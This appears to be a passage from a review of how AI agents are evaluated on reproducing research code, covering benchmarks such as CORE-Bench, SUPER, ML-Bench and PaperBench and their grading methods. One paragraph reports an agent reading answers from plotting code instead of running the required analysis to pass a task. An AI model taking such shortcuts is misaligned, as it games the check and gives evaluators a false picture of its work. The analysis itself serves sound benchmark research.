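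Benchmark designers have good reasons to ignore the steps, mainly that a task can often be done correctly in many ways. Bogin and colleagues chose to compare final answers partly because this accepts valid solutions that differ from the expert's. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers not to require a fixed sequence of tool calls on complex tasks, because a model may take an unexpected but correct path. The graders in *FACET* (2026), a system that generates command-line tasks, likewise check the final files and behavior without looking at the commands or intermediate files.

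In the drug-grouping task, an agent running GPT-5.4 in OpenCode could not install a required package, so it wrote a small substitute with only the part it needed. It then ran the full analysis and got the right answer. A grader that checked whether the package was installed would have marked this sensible solution as a failure.

Outcome scoring is also cheap and objective, because a program can compare two numbers almost instantly and gives the same verdict every time. Anthropic lists speed, low cost, objectivity and reproducibility among the strengths of graders written as code. Having people read trajectories offers none of these advantages. Zhang and colleagues needed three experts and about 84 hours to label 184 failed runs, or nearly half an hour per run, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

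The remaining argument, that users care about results, holds for much everyday work. Someone who asks for a model's accuracy wants the right number and may not mind how many installation attempts it took. But customer service in regulated industries also requires following a set procedure. When *CXBench* (2026) tested models on such tasks, two models tied at 77.5% when only the outcome counted, but passed 13.3% and 21.7% of tasks when the procedure counted too. Reproduction falls between these two cases, because a researcher checking whether a paper's code supports its claims has reason to care if the agent replaced that code with its own.

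The argument about valid alternatives applies just as strongly to diagnosis, because any method that compares an agent's steps with a reference solution may mistake an unusual but valid approach for an error, as with the substitute package. The argument about what users want matters much less, because a developer already knows that the run failed and wants to know why.

Although the low cost and objectivity of outcome grading do not make a single score more informative, they make it practical to run the same agent many times under different conditions. A developer who suspects that setup is the problem can supply a finished environment and see how much the score rises. Identifying the decisive error also depends on the outcome grader, because the definition of that error requires a verdict on both the original run and the corrected one. If the grader wrongly rejects a correct answer, the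 trajectory contains no error to find.

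## Comparing scores when part of the work is done for the agent

Besides a finished environment, a developer can supply the finished product of any other single stage, such as the output of a successful run, and rerun the agent. The developer then takes the change in score as the amount the agent was losing at that stage.

The method assumes that nothing else changes when the stage is supplied, including the tasks, the agent and its budget. CORE-Bench, SUPER and ML-Bench each allow such a comparison, but none fully meets that condition.

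### Subtracting and dividing

If an agent has to succeed at every stage, a perfect environment raises its score by

(1 − setup rate) × running rate × reporting rate

The gain from perfect setup therefore depends on the later stages as well as on the agent's own setup ability. Perfect setup raised the score of the earlier agent that was weak at setup from 0.216 to 0.72, a gain of about 0.50. If that agent's reporting rate were 0.2 instead of 0.8, its score would rise from 0.054 to 0.18, a gain of about 0.13. The agent is equally bad at setup in both cases, but its setup failures appear to lower the score by only a quarter as much in the second.

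Dividing the scores avoids this problem, since 0.216/0.72 and 0.054/0.18 both equal 0.3, the setup rate. A developer who wants to know how much the score would improve still needs the difference.

The effects of separate stages on the score also can't be added together. An agent with a success rate of 0.6 at each of three stages gains 0.144 from perfect setup alone and 0.144 from perfect running alone, but 0.384 from both together. If a benchmark removes one kind of help after another, the drop in score it assigns to each stage depends on the order of removal.

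### CORE-Bench's three levels

Siegel and colleagues designed CORE-Bench with such comparisons in mind. The questions about a paper are the same at all three levels, and only the help changes:

- **Easy:** The agent gets the complete output of a successful run and only has to find the answers in it.
- **Medium:** The agent gets the Dockerfile and instructions for using it. It has to run the code in the container and then find the answers.
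- **Hard:** The agent gets neither the Dockerfile nor the file with the run command. It has to install the dependencies, work out the command, run the code and find the answers.

In 2024, Siegel and colleagues tested AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, and CORE-Agent, a version they had adapted to the benchmark. Each agent ran with GPT-4o and with the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Easy minus Medium | Medium minus Hard |
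|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o | 60.00% | 57.78% | 21.48% | 2.22 | 36.30 |
| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o-mini | 44.44% | 32.59% | 16.30% | 11.85 | 16.29 |
| AutoGPT, GPT-4o | 35.56% | 37.78% | 6.67% | −2.22 | 31.11 |
| AutoGPT, GPT-4o-mini | 8.89% | 2.22% | 2.22% | 6.67 | 0.00 |

Taken at face value, the first row splits the best agent's failures into three parts. The agent lost 40 points even when it was given the finished output, often because it looked for the answer in the wrong file. It lost another 2 points when it had to run the container itself, and another 36 when it had neither the container nor the run command.

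One of the Hard tasks shows how much work a Dockerfile can save. CORE-Agent had to run a simulation that depended on the `network-diffusion` package. The repository had no requirements file, so the agent installed version 0.14.4. The script then failed because it needed a component available only in version 0.6. The agent correctly suspected that it needed an older version and searched the web for the right one, but reached its spending limit before finding it. The Dockerfile would probably have prevented this problem.

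The 36-point drop is too large to come from a few unlucky runs. Siegel and colleagues ran CORE-Agent three times at each level, and with GPT-4o the 95% confidence intervals were ±4.5 points on Easy and Medium and ±2.6 on Hard. The 2-point difference between Easy and Medium is well within those intervals. With 45 test papers, one task is worth 2.2 points, and AutoGPT's apparent improvement from Easy to Medium is also a single task.

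The cause of the large drop is harder to identify because Hard removes both the Dockerfile and the run command. Finding the command is probably the smaller problem, since the prompt describes in words how to run the code, and Siegel and colleagues selected papers for which a fairly simple command was enough. One CORE-Bench prompt, quoted in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, gives the agent the names of three scripts and the order in which to run them. But without a version of the benchmark that removes only the Dockerfile, no one can tell how much of the 36-point drop each removal caused.

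CORE-Agent also had different instructions at each level. The Easy version included hints on reading PDFs and choosing among figures. The Medium version added advice about file paths, and the Hard version also included an instruction to list and install the dependencies before running any code. That instruction should have helped on Hard, so the drop might have been larger without it. AutoGPT had no hints written for the benchmark, so its scores can be compared across levels without this complication. With GPT-4o, AutoGPT's Hard score was 18% of its Medium score, compared with 37% for CORE-Agent, but AutoGPT's figures come from single runs and its Hard score reflects only three solved tasks.

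Installation also uses money that an agent could spend on later stages. CORE-Agent with GPT-4o spent an average of $1.20 per task on Medium and $2.96 on Hard, with a limit of $4. When Siegel and colleagues raised the limit to $10 on the development papers, the Hard score rose only from 26% to 31%. The agent tended to stay stuck on the same problem, so the budget probably explains only a small part of the drop.

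### When agents do not use the help

Comparing levels also assumes that an agent uses the help it gets. On Medium, AutoGPT sometimes read the README and tried to install everything by hand instead of running the container. CORE-Agent with GPT-4o-mini did the same on one Medium task, although its prompt told it to use Docker, and it failed at setup. It found the instructions for the container, then started installing packages individually and ran into one version conflict after another. More than 60 steps later it was repeatedly opening the same file, and it eventually ran out of space in its context window.

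Newer models can have similar trouble. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* audited runs of the Inspect Evals version of CORE-Bench by GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Problems configuring the environment were by far the most common reason for failure on Medium. Setup therefore still lowers the Medium scores from those runs, so subtracting the Hard score from the Medium score would underestimate how much setup affects performance.

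Shortcuts can have the same effect. The audit found that the answers to Easy and Medium tasks were often visible in plotting code or results files. In the task with three scripts, GPT-5.4 read the labels of two lines from the plotting script and never ran the full sequence. If the same shortcut works on Hard, the agent can pass at both levels without a working environment, and the task adds nothing to the difference between their scores.

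The subtraction is also uninformative for very weak and very strong agents. AutoGPT with GPT-4o-mini solved one task on Medium and one on Hard, so removing the Dockerfile appears not to have lowered its score. The best agent that Nadgir and colleagues tested solved all 39 of the corrected Hard tasks, so a prepared environment could not have raised its score.

Agents between these extremes still have something to gain, but how much depends heavily on the scaffold. On the corrected tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding tool, and 51.3% in CORE-Agent. That difference of almost 44 points is larger than the 2024 drop between Medium and Hard. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 26.7% in CORE-Agent and 11.1% in a general-purpose scaffold on the original Hard tasks. Both studies tested only Hard or tasks derived from it, so neither offers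 a newer comparison between levels.

### SUPER's masked problems

Bogin and colleagues used the expert solutions in SUPER to isolate smaller parts of the work. Each solution is a notebook, and they made a sub-problem from it in four steps:

1. Choose a group of cells that deal with one difficulty, such as making code written for a GPU run on an ordinary processor.
2. Remove, or "mask", those cells.
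3. Run the expert's other cells that do not depend on the missing ones, so that this part of the work is already done.
4. Give the agent a narrower goal, such as getting `train.py` to run successfully.

The agent receives the expert's cells as a history of earlier actions and continues from there. The grader checks the agent's answer the same way as on a whole task. The 45 expert solutions yielded 152 sub-problems.

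The best agent, SWE-Agent with GPT-4o, scored 46.1% on the sub-problems and 16.3% on whole tasks. The sub-problems cover many kinds of work, so the gap between these scores doesn't show how much any particular stage lowers the score. Bogin and colleagues also allowed 400,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) for a sub-problem and 600,000 for a whole task, so the agent had two thirds of the budget for a much smaller piece of work.

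Multiplying the success rates does not explain the whole-task score either. With about 3.4 sub-problems per task, an agent with an independent 46.1% chance on each would finish only about 7% of whole tasks, less than half the actual score. Partial credit may account for some of the difference. Difficulties probably also cluster in certain repositories, so that an agent completes some tasks easily and fails at several points in others.

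The results by type are more informative. The number of sub-problems in each row is calculated from the percentages that Bogin and colleagues report. The table leaves out four miscellaneous sub-problems.

| Work removed from the expert's solution | Sub-problems | Average lines of expert code | Agent's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the code run without a GPU | 11 | 5.1 | 73% |
| Fixing bugs and other errors | 14 | 5.8 | 61% |
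| Installing the right dependencies | 30 | 4.1 | 54% |
| Reaching the final goal, such as running the evaluation and reporting its result | 38 | 6.5 | 43% |
| Setting the experiment's options | 19 | 8.2 | 38% |
| Loading and preparing the data | 36 | 22.7 | 27% |

Bogin and colleagues conclude that agents do better when they have a specific error message to work from. Preparing a new dataset is more open-ended and requires reading the repository's code, which the agents often failed to do. They sometimes invented options that the script did not have, such as `n_examples=10`.

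That explanation is plausible, but the amount of work could also explain much of the pattern. The three easiest types also have the shortest expert solutions, and data problems need by far the most code. Comparing short data problems with equally short dependency problems would help separate the two explanations. Some groups are also small. For example, 73% of 11 sub-problems is only about eight.

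These results are compatible with those from CORE-Bench, where taking away the environment caused the largest drop, because the two benchmarks test different work. A dependency sub-problem in SUPER contains one difficulty in an environment that an expert has otherwise prepared, while an agent on CORE-Bench's Hard level has to build the whole environment. If that involved three independent conflicts, each with a 54% chance of success, the agent would resolve all three only 16% of the time. SUPER also left out solutions that needed a different version of Python. And CORE-Bench agents rerun a paper's original analysis on its original data, so they rarely face the data and configuration problems that were hardest in SUPER.

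A more basic objection to masking is that the agent starts from an expert's work instead of its own. The experts could delete their failed attempts, so the history usually contains only commands that worked. An agent that reaches the same point by itself may have installed conflicting packages, edited the wrong file or misunderstood how the code works. *SWE-Residual* found that coding agents did much worse when continuing from another agent's slightly flawed work. The masked scores may therefore overstate how well an agent would handle the same difficulty midway through a real run.

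The scores may also be biased in the other direction, because the experts could read the repository in an ordinary editor, which leaves no trace in the notebook. An agent that takes over from an expert therefore has to find out where the options are set, which it might already know if it had explored the code itself. Bogin and colleagues did not test how agents would do from their own intermediate states, so the size of either effect is unknown.

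### Why ML-Bench's agents did better with less help

In ML-Bench, GPT-4o scored higher when less was prepared for it. It solved 32.99% of the problems in one attempt when its code ran in a prepared environment, and 76.47% as an agent that started from a container without the essential packages. Subtracting one score from the other to estimate the effect of setup would imply that doing its own setup raised GPT-4o's score by 43 points.

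The two settings differed in several ways at once. In the prepared environment, Tang and colleagues gave the model the repository as text and asked it to write the code. The model could not run anything or try again. The agent could run its code, read the error messages and revise the code as often as its budget allowed. It could also open any file, while the prepared environment truncated repositories that did not fit into the model's input, one of which is more than 20 million tokens long.

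Extra attempts help even without feedback. With five independent tries in the prepared environment, GPT-4o solved 46.20% of the problems at least once, 13 points more than with one try.

Feedback can help more. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the environment already set up in every run. The study removed functions from the code of published machine-learning papers and asked a model to rewrite them, run the experiment and report the results. GPT-4o succeeded on 8.3% of tasks when it followed a fixed sequence of steps and on 35.3% when it could choose its own actions and debug. o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, improved only from 27.8% to 33.3%. The agents' first attempts crashed 69.4% of the time, but 18.6% of runs recovered and ended with correct code. A similar gain from feedback in ML-Bench could easily hide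 a large drop in scores caused by setup.

The agent was also tested on only 68 of the 260 test problems, but judging by GPT-4's results, that is probably not the main reason for the difference. GPT-4's scores in the prepared environment all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 68 (30.88% is 21 problems, for example), so Tang and colleagues apparently used the smaller set for GPT-4 in both settings. As an agent, GPT-4 scored 58.82% in the OpenDevin scaffold, 42.64% in SWE-Agent and 8.82% in AutoGen. Compared with the 30.88% score, moving to the bare container seems to have raised GPT-4's result by 28 points in OpenDevin and lowered it by 22 in AutoGen.

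ML-Bench also has a better-controlled comparison, which concerns reading the repository. Tang and colleagues kept the prepared environment and changed only the text that the model received:

- the whole repository, with the README files first and the rest cut off where necessary;
- passages selected automatically by a keyword search;
- the README passage that the human annotators had identified as containing what the model needed.

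In one attempt, GPT-4o scored 32.99% with the whole repository, 26.16% with the keyword search and 36.42% with the right passage. Giving it the right passage added only about 3 points over the whole repository and about 10 over the keyword search. Even with the passage, it failed almost two thirds of the time, so finding the instructions was not its main difficulty.

For other models, the effect was sometimes larger and sometimes went the other way. Claude 3 Opus improved from 13.46% with the whole repository to 25.52% with the right passage, while Claude 3 Sonnet fell from 27.40% to 21.92%. Sonnet's score may have fallen because the passage replaced the rest of the repository, which might have contained useful details such as the exact names of options. A test of whether finding the passage is the problem should provide the passage along with the whole repository.

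### Varying the code instead of the environment

More recent studies have varied how much of the authors' code an agent receives. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks* (2026) comes closest to a clean comparison. It uses 16 articles from *Psychological Science* whose results had passed the journal's own reproducibility check. Two agents attempted each task with and without the authors' code, using the same software around the model and a standardized prompt. A result counted as reproduced only if all of its values matched.

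GPT-5.5 reproduced 73.3% of results with the authors' code and 39.5% without it. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced 69.9% with the code and 41.3% without it. Having the code therefore raised their scores by about 34 and 29 percentage points, respectively, on the same papers. This is better evidence of the code's effect than the differences between RECLAIM's tiers, which contain different papers.

Besides access to the code, the conditions differed in the work they required. Agents with the code could make only minor changes to it before producing a complete set of results, while agents without it had to design the analysis themselves. There was only one attempt per task in each condition. The scores also depend on the grading rule. Without an allowance for rounding, GPT-5.5's score with the code drops from 73.3% to 57.4%, while Claude's hardly changes.

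Kim and colleagues varied the amount of missing code more gradually, removing between one and five functions. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 35.3% with one function missing to 8.5% with two, and most models scored close to zero with five missing. The environment was the same every time, so setup cannot explain the decline.

Removing more functions gave agents more experiments to reproduce as well as more code to rewrite. An agent had to get the results of every affected experiment right to within 5%, and the average number of affected experiments rose from about six with one function missing to almost nine with two and more than eleven with five.

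The mix of papers also changed with the number of missing functions. Kim and colleagues took 85 functions from four papers, 33 of them from a single paper, and sampled at random from the possible combinations. That paper accounts for 39% of the tasks with one missing function but 86% of the possible combinations of five. If that paper was unusually hard, scores would appear to decline more steeply than they would with a fixed mix of papers.

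### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

To isolate how much environment setup lowers an agent's score, an evaluator would run the same agent on the same papers twice, once on a bare machine and once with a finished environment. The model, scaffold, tools, general instructions and grader would stay the same, and the agent could run and debug its code in both conditions.

CORE-Bench could vary the run command separately from the Dockerfile by providing four versions of each task: one with both, one with neither, and one with each alone. Comparing the versions that differ only in the Dockerfile would show how much having to install the software lowers the score, both when the agent is given the command and when it isn't. The difference between those two drops would show how far the problems of installing the software and working out the command interact.

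Someone would also have to run the paper's code in the supplied environment to check it, and confirm from the trajectories that the agent used that environment. The budget also affects the comparison, because an agent that spends an hour on installation has less time for the analysis. Giving both agents the same total budget measures the full effect of setup, including the lost time, while giving them the same budget after setup measures only the effect of having a worse environment.

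To address the objection to SUPER, researchers could let the agent attempt the setup, then give it a working environment but keep its history of commands and errors. Comparing that run with one that starts in the same working environment without the history would show how much the history affects the later stages.

The comparison should also be made task by task, because an agent can pass in one condition and fail in the other by chance. Let b be the number of tasks it solves only with the prepared environment, c the number it solves only without it, and n the total. The gain is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately

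√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose 15 of 45 tasks pass only with the prepared environment and 3 pass only without it. The prepared environment then raises the pass rate by 27 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 43. A benchmark of CORE-Bench's size could therefore detect a large drop in score when the agent has to do the setup itself, but could not measure the drop precisely. Running each task several times would reduce the uncertainty from the agent's inconsistency, but only adding more papers would reduce the rest.

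## Checkpoints and rubrics that give partial credit

Supplying part of the work changes the task the agent faces. Graders can also check several intermediate results as well as the final answer, without intervening in the run. Measuring progress, giving partial credit and finding failures are different purposes, though benchmark papers often treat such checks as serving all three at once.

Suppose an agent installs the software, trains a model to predict the wrong column of a dataset, and reports the model's accuracy. It completed every stage, so its progress is complete, but how much credit it deserves is a matter of judgment. One grader might give it 80% because only one step was wrong, and another might give it nothing because the accuracy is meaningless. Neither its progress nor its credit is enough to locate the failure in the data loading, because an agent with a mistake elsewhere could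 have the same progress and credit.

### SUPER's landmarks

Bogin and colleagues picked two to six *landmarks* per task from the expert's notebook, with an average of three. A landmark is an output pattern that shows a particular step ran, such as a message that training is complete or a data-loading progress bar that reaches 100%. The landmark score is the share of a task's landmarks that appear anywhere in the output of the agent's commands. An agent gets credit for the landmarks it reached even if it never submits an answer.

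The table gives both scores, in percent, for the 45 whole tasks. ReAct is a simple scaffold in which the model alternates between writing a thought and issuing a command. ReAct-SUPER adds a command for editing files.

| Agent | Accuracy | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, GPT-4o | 16.3 | 36.8 |
| ReAct-SUPER, GPT-4o | 14.4 | 42.6 |
| ReAct, GPT-4o | 12.2 | 33.6 |
| ReAct-SUPER, Llama 3.1 70B | 6.1 | 9.6 |
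| SWE-Agent, Llama 3.1 70B | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| ReAct-SUPER, GPT-4o mini | 5.6 | 20.6 |
| SWE-Agent, GPT-4o mini | 3.3 | 16.1 |
| ReAct-SUPER, Mixtral 8x22B | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| SWE-Agent, Mixtral 8x22B | 1.1 | 0.0 |

Landmark scores can show improvements that barely change accuracy. With GPT-4o, the editing command raised the landmark score by 9 points but accuracy by only about 2, which is no more than the variation between runs. On the 152 sub-problems, SWE-Agent with GPT-4o had an accuracy of 46.1% and a landmark score of 74.9%.

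The score can be too high or too low. Suppose the task of training a model with the memory-saving optimizer has three landmarks: the packages install, the data loads and the training finishes. An agent that sets the wrong learning rate reaches all three and scores 100%, even if the accuracy it reports is wrong. Another agent might write its own training loop with the correct settings and get the right accuracy. If that loop never prints the repository's messages about loading and training, the agent gets credit for only one landmark.

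Bogin and colleagues acknowledge both problems but consider the second unlikely. The table does show a small sign of it, however. SWE-Agent with Mixtral reached no landmarks, yet its accuracy was 1.1%, equivalent to half credit on one of the 45 tasks. It presumably guessed a value or found it in a way that the landmarks did not cover.

The first problem is probably more common. For automatic tasks, Bogin and colleagues check only that a script ran. On the sub-problems, this check agreed with whether the agent had reached more than half of the landmarks in 90% of cases, but it agreed with accuracy in only 69%. Landmarks therefore seem to track whether code ran more closely than whether it did the right thing.

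A missing landmark can still narrow down where a run stopped. An agent stuck on the import error in the optimizer task would have installed the packages and loaded the data, but never finished training. But the error came from the version of `transformers` installed in the first step, whose landmark was present, so someone relying on the landmarks would start looking in the wrong place. The published averages help even less, because they combine all the landmarks without showing which ones the agents missed.

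### PaperBench's rubrics

PaperBench has a much finer set of checks. For each of its 20 papers, Starace and colleagues worked with one of its original authors to break the replication into a tree of requirements. The top requirement is to reproduce the paper's core contributions. The branches divide this into methods and experiments, then into smaller pieces, until each leaf is a single requirement that a grader can pass or fail. One leaf, for instance, requires the code to rescale a reward signal to between 0 and 1 and sort it into 32 bins. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves.

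There are three types of leaf. A code leaf is met if the agent implemented something correctly. An execution leaf is met if a particular experiment ran when the graders executed the agent's script. A result leaf is met if the output agrees with a finding in the paper.

The score of each branch is the weighted average of the scores below it. If a branch has two leaves with weights of 3 and 1, and the agent passes only the first, the branch scores 0.75. Starace and colleagues set the weights by importance to the paper, not by difficulty.

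The totals look quite different when broken down by type of leaf. All scores are percentages of the available credit.

| Attempt | Code | Execution | Results | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 21.0 |
| o1, in a scaffold that prevents it from stopping early | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 24.4 |
| Best of three human attempts, on three papers | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 | 41.4 |

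Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned almost all of its 21% score from code and matched less than 1% of the results. It scored 35.4% on code, so the code leaves must carry nearly 60% of the weight to produce that total. An agent could therefore, in principle, earn more than half of the credit without running anything. The agents' scripts ran for an average of five and a half minutes, although the graders allowed 12 hours, which suggests that few of them attempted the full experiments. Even the human experts earned most of their credit from code.

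Starace and colleagues also offer a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades only the code. For o1, scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48, so the code-only score is a weak guide to the full score.

Experts needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt by hand, so a language model, o3-mini, grades each leaf separately instead, for about $66 per attempt. To test it, Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers and compared their verdicts with the model's. They used the F1 score to measure agreement, which is 1 when the judge makes no mistakes and falls when it passes bad work or fails good work. The judge scored 0.83 overall, compared with 0.49 for random verdicts.

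The judge did best on result leaves (0.94) and worst on code leaves (0.72), probably because comparing two numbers is easier than reading a program and deciding whether it is correct. Unfortunately, the agents earned nearly all of their credit on code leaves.

A developer can learn more from the leaf types than from a final score, since they separate missing code from code that never ran and code that gave the wrong result. But Starace and colleagues note that the rubric does not specify which earlier requirements a later one needs. A single mistake can therefore fail many leaves. For example, an agent that does not submit the script that runs its experiments automatically fails every execution and result leaf. For a paper on neural networks that solve physics equations, that is 1,837 of the 1,963 leaves.

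### When an average hides a failed stage

A weighted average lets good work on one part of a task make up for a failure on another, even when the failure makes the good work useless. The table uses hypothetical weights to compare the agent that trained on the wrong column with one that did everything correctly until it ran out of time.

| Requirement | Weight | Wrong column | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
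| Install the software | 0.2 | Pass | Pass |
| Load the right data | 0.2 | Fail | Pass |
| Train the model | 0.3 | Pass | Pass |
| Test the model | 0.2 | Pass | Fail |
| Report the accuracy | 0.1 | Pass | Fail |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.8** | **0.7** |

The first agent scores higher, although its model is worthless and someone would have to redo the training. The second agent has a good model that only needs testing.

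One remedy is to give credit for a requirement only if the agent also met everything it depends on. The first agent would then keep only the 0.2 for installation, while the second would still score 0.7. This would also help developers locate failures, because they could look for the first failed requirement whose prerequisites all passed, which would be data loading for the first agent and testing for the second. Starace and colleagues suggest recording such dependencies in future rubrics. However, an agent may then lose credit for using a valid fallback that skips a supposed prerequisite.

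PaperBench's scores are from early 2025, but agents in 2026 show a similar gap between partial and complete success. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark despite its name, tested ten agents on 93 papers from fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. The agents had to build each experiment in specialist simulation software. Graders reran the work from scratch and scored it against a rubric, counting it as a full reproduction if it earned more than 90% of the credit. The best agent, GPT-6-Astra, averaged 59% but fully reproduced only 13 papers, or 14%. In *PRBench* (2026), which uses physics papers, the best agent scored 34% overall, and no agent reproduced a paper from start to finish.

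Wu and colleagues divide their rubrics into modeling, execution and validation. Validation covers the analysis and whether the numbers support the paper's claim. The agent earned at least 80% of the credit for both modeling and execution in 304 attempts, but only 53 of these were full reproductions.

The average scores were 63% for modeling, 62% for execution and 43% for validation. A modeling mistake can lower the validation score, so the low average doesn't prove that agents are worst at checking their results. For example, a simulation with a wrong parameter may run perfectly and produce the wrong numbers. On one task about an optical coupler, GPT-6-Astra earned full credit for execution but only 42% for validation. Those scores show that the simulation ran and that its results were inadequate, but not whether the mistake was in the model or in the analysis.

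Even with more checkpoints, a grader would still need to know which ones depend on each other. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) has 3,128 checkpoints for 39 social-science replications, or about 80 each, so one early mistake in a replication could fail dozens of them.

### Telling weak agents apart

The main argument for partial credit is that it separates agents whose success rates are all close to zero. Four of the agents in *PAPERBENCHX* fully reproduced seven papers each, so that count wouldn't help a developer choose between them, but their average scores ranged from 41% for GLM-5.3 to 53% for Claude Opus 5.

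The differences can be even larger among weaker agents. *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 275 data-science tasks on a desktop computer, which they operate using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Each task is scored from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.95 or more counts as success. OpenCUA-72B and a combination of Jedi-7B with GPT-4o each succeeded on two tasks (0.73%), but their average scores were 0.10 and 0.31 respectively.

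Partial credit is worth reporting, especially during development, when an all-or-nothing score may stay at zero through several real improvements. However, the score alone does not show where an agent failed. On tasks with a numerical answer, the DSAgentBench grader checks that the agent's script runs and that the output file exists before it checks the number, and it gives points for intermediate steps. An average of 0.31 could come from many runs that produced a file with the wrong number or from fewer runs that were nearly right, and agents with these two patterns would need different fixes.

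The ranking of agents also depends on what earns credit. In SUPER, ReAct-SUPER with GPT-4o scores higher than SWE-Agent on landmarks but lower on accuracy, though the accuracy gap is small enough to be due to chance.

### Rating the paper instead of the run

*ClaroAI-Bench* (O'Connell, May 2026) rates 35 biomedical papers with a five-part score that resembles a set of checkpoints: whether the data can be found, whether they are accessible, whether the code is available, whether the software environment can be rebuilt, and whether the results can be reproduced. The first four ratings predict the fifth fairly well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.68, where 1 means the two rankings are identical.

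The first four ratings, though, describe the paper rather than what an agent did with it. Papers with accessible data and code scored 2.9 times as high on reproduction as restricted ones. Some of that correlation is unsurprising, since no agent can rerun an analysis without the data. The ratings help predict which papers will be difficult, but they cannot explain why a particular run failed. On the same 33 computational papers, Claude Code with all its tools reproduced 20 and an agent limited to a command line reproduced none, so the difference must come from the agents.

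O'Connell also had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the papers. Their ratings of code availability agreed closely, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.97 between pairs of models. They agreed least on whether the environment could be rebuilt, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.81. A model can see whether a link to the code exists, but it is hard to tell from a list of packages whether they will install and work together. Building the environment would be a more reliable test than asking another model.

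### DSAgentBench's first failure step

Unlike the other benchmarks, DSAgentBench combines partial credit with an explicit record of where runs fail. For seven of their agents, Rahman and colleagues report a *first failure step*, the earliest step at which an error is detected. They inspected 604 runs of closed models and 150 of open ones by hand, but give no rule for what counts as detecting an error.

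That omission matters because the recorded step often seems to be where the agent stopped, not where it first went wrong. Agents had at most 15 steps, and the median first failure step was 15 for five of the seven agents. One of these, OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, used all 15 steps in every run. Rahman and colleagues attribute 94% of its failures to poor *grounding*, or trouble connecting the instructions with what is on the screen. An agent with that problem would probably click on the wrong thing well before its last step.

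The description of the open models has the same problem. According to the text, they fail especially early, often because they cannot open or control the terminal, but the accompanying figures place 71% to 100% of their failures late in the run. Both could be true if the text refers to the first mistake and the figures refer to the point where the run ended.

Some evidence suggests that running out of steps was not the main cause of GPT-4o's failures. It used all 15 steps in 94% of runs, and its median first failure step was also 15. But when Rahman and colleagues raised the limit to 50 steps, its success rate rose only from 24.5% to 25.8%, about the same as the difference between two runs of the benchmark at the original limit.

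## Testing environment setup on its own

The best 2024 agent's score on CORE-Bench fell by 36 points when it had neither the Dockerfile nor the run command, but the comparison does not show how much of the drop came from installing software. A more direct test makes installation the whole task. The agent gets a repository and a nearly empty machine, and the graders examine the resulting environment.

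Results from *GitTaskBench* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) give some reason to test environment setup separately. The benchmark gave agents 54 everyday jobs to do with existing repositories, such as coloring a photo or removing noise from a recording. Human experts had already completed every job, following each repository's instructions. The best agent completed 48%, and Ni and colleagues attribute over half of the failures to steps such as setting up the environment and resolving dependencies.

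### When an environment counts as set up

An environment is ready when the repository's code can run in it, but a repository may contain dozens of scripts, too many to test with every option. Each benchmark therefore uses a narrower test of success. In the SUPER example, checking only that the packages installed would have passed the environment with the wrong version of `transformers`.

*EnvBench* (2025) contains 329 Python repositories and 665 that use Java or a related language. *Multi-Docker-Eval* (2025) covers nine programming languages, with 334 tasks from 40 repositories according to *Speculative Forking* (2026). *ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on machine-learning code that needs a GPU. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the criteria of four more benchmarks: Installamatic, SetupBench, Repo2Run and ExecutionAgent. The table orders all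 of these criteria roughly from loosest to strictest. An *import* is a line of code that loads a package.

| Criterion | Benchmark | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The container builds | A first step in several benchmarks | Packages may be missing or have the wrong version |
| Every import matches an installed package | *EnvBench*, for Python | A package may be present but fail to load |
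| The code compiles | *EnvBench*, for Java and related languages | The program may crash when it starts |
| The testing tool can load the repository's tests | Repo2Run | Every test may fail |
| At least one test passes | Installamatic | Most of the code may not work |
| Particular tests give the expected results | ExecutionAgent, *Multi-Docker-Eval* | Code without tests may not work |
| A command typical of the repository's use succeeds | SetupBench | Other uses may fail |
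| The machine-learning library can reach the GPU | ResearchEnvBench | The repository's own code may not run |
| The entry point runs | ResearchEnvBench | The result may be wrong |

ExecutionAgent requires the numbers of passed, failed and skipped tests to match those expected. Multi-Docker-Eval uses tests that should fail on the original code and pass after a known fix, which shows that the environment can be used to distinguish working code from broken code. Sources differ on Installamatic's criteria. Wang and colleagues say it checks only that the build succeeds, while Li and colleagues say it also requires a test to pass. A second, unrelated benchmark called EnvBench, introduced in *EnvAgent* (2026), checks for the necessary files and settings in 54 repositories and tries selected commands, mostly without running the full application.

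The order in the table is approximate, because a criterion that looks looser can be harder to meet. The import check uses a tool called pyright, which reads the Python code without running it and lists imports that match no installed package. Some of those packages may be optional, meaning that only some features need them. In one case from *EnvBench*, a model's script for the `tablib` repository ran without errors but left out optional dependencies. The best agent in 2025 met the benchmark's criteria for 6.69% of the Python repositories and 29.47% of the others, and the Python figure may partly reflect missing packages that most users don't need. GPU visibility doesn't fit the order neatly either. It provides information about the hardware that ordinary tests do not, but an agent can achieve it by installing one popular library and ignoring the rest of the repository.

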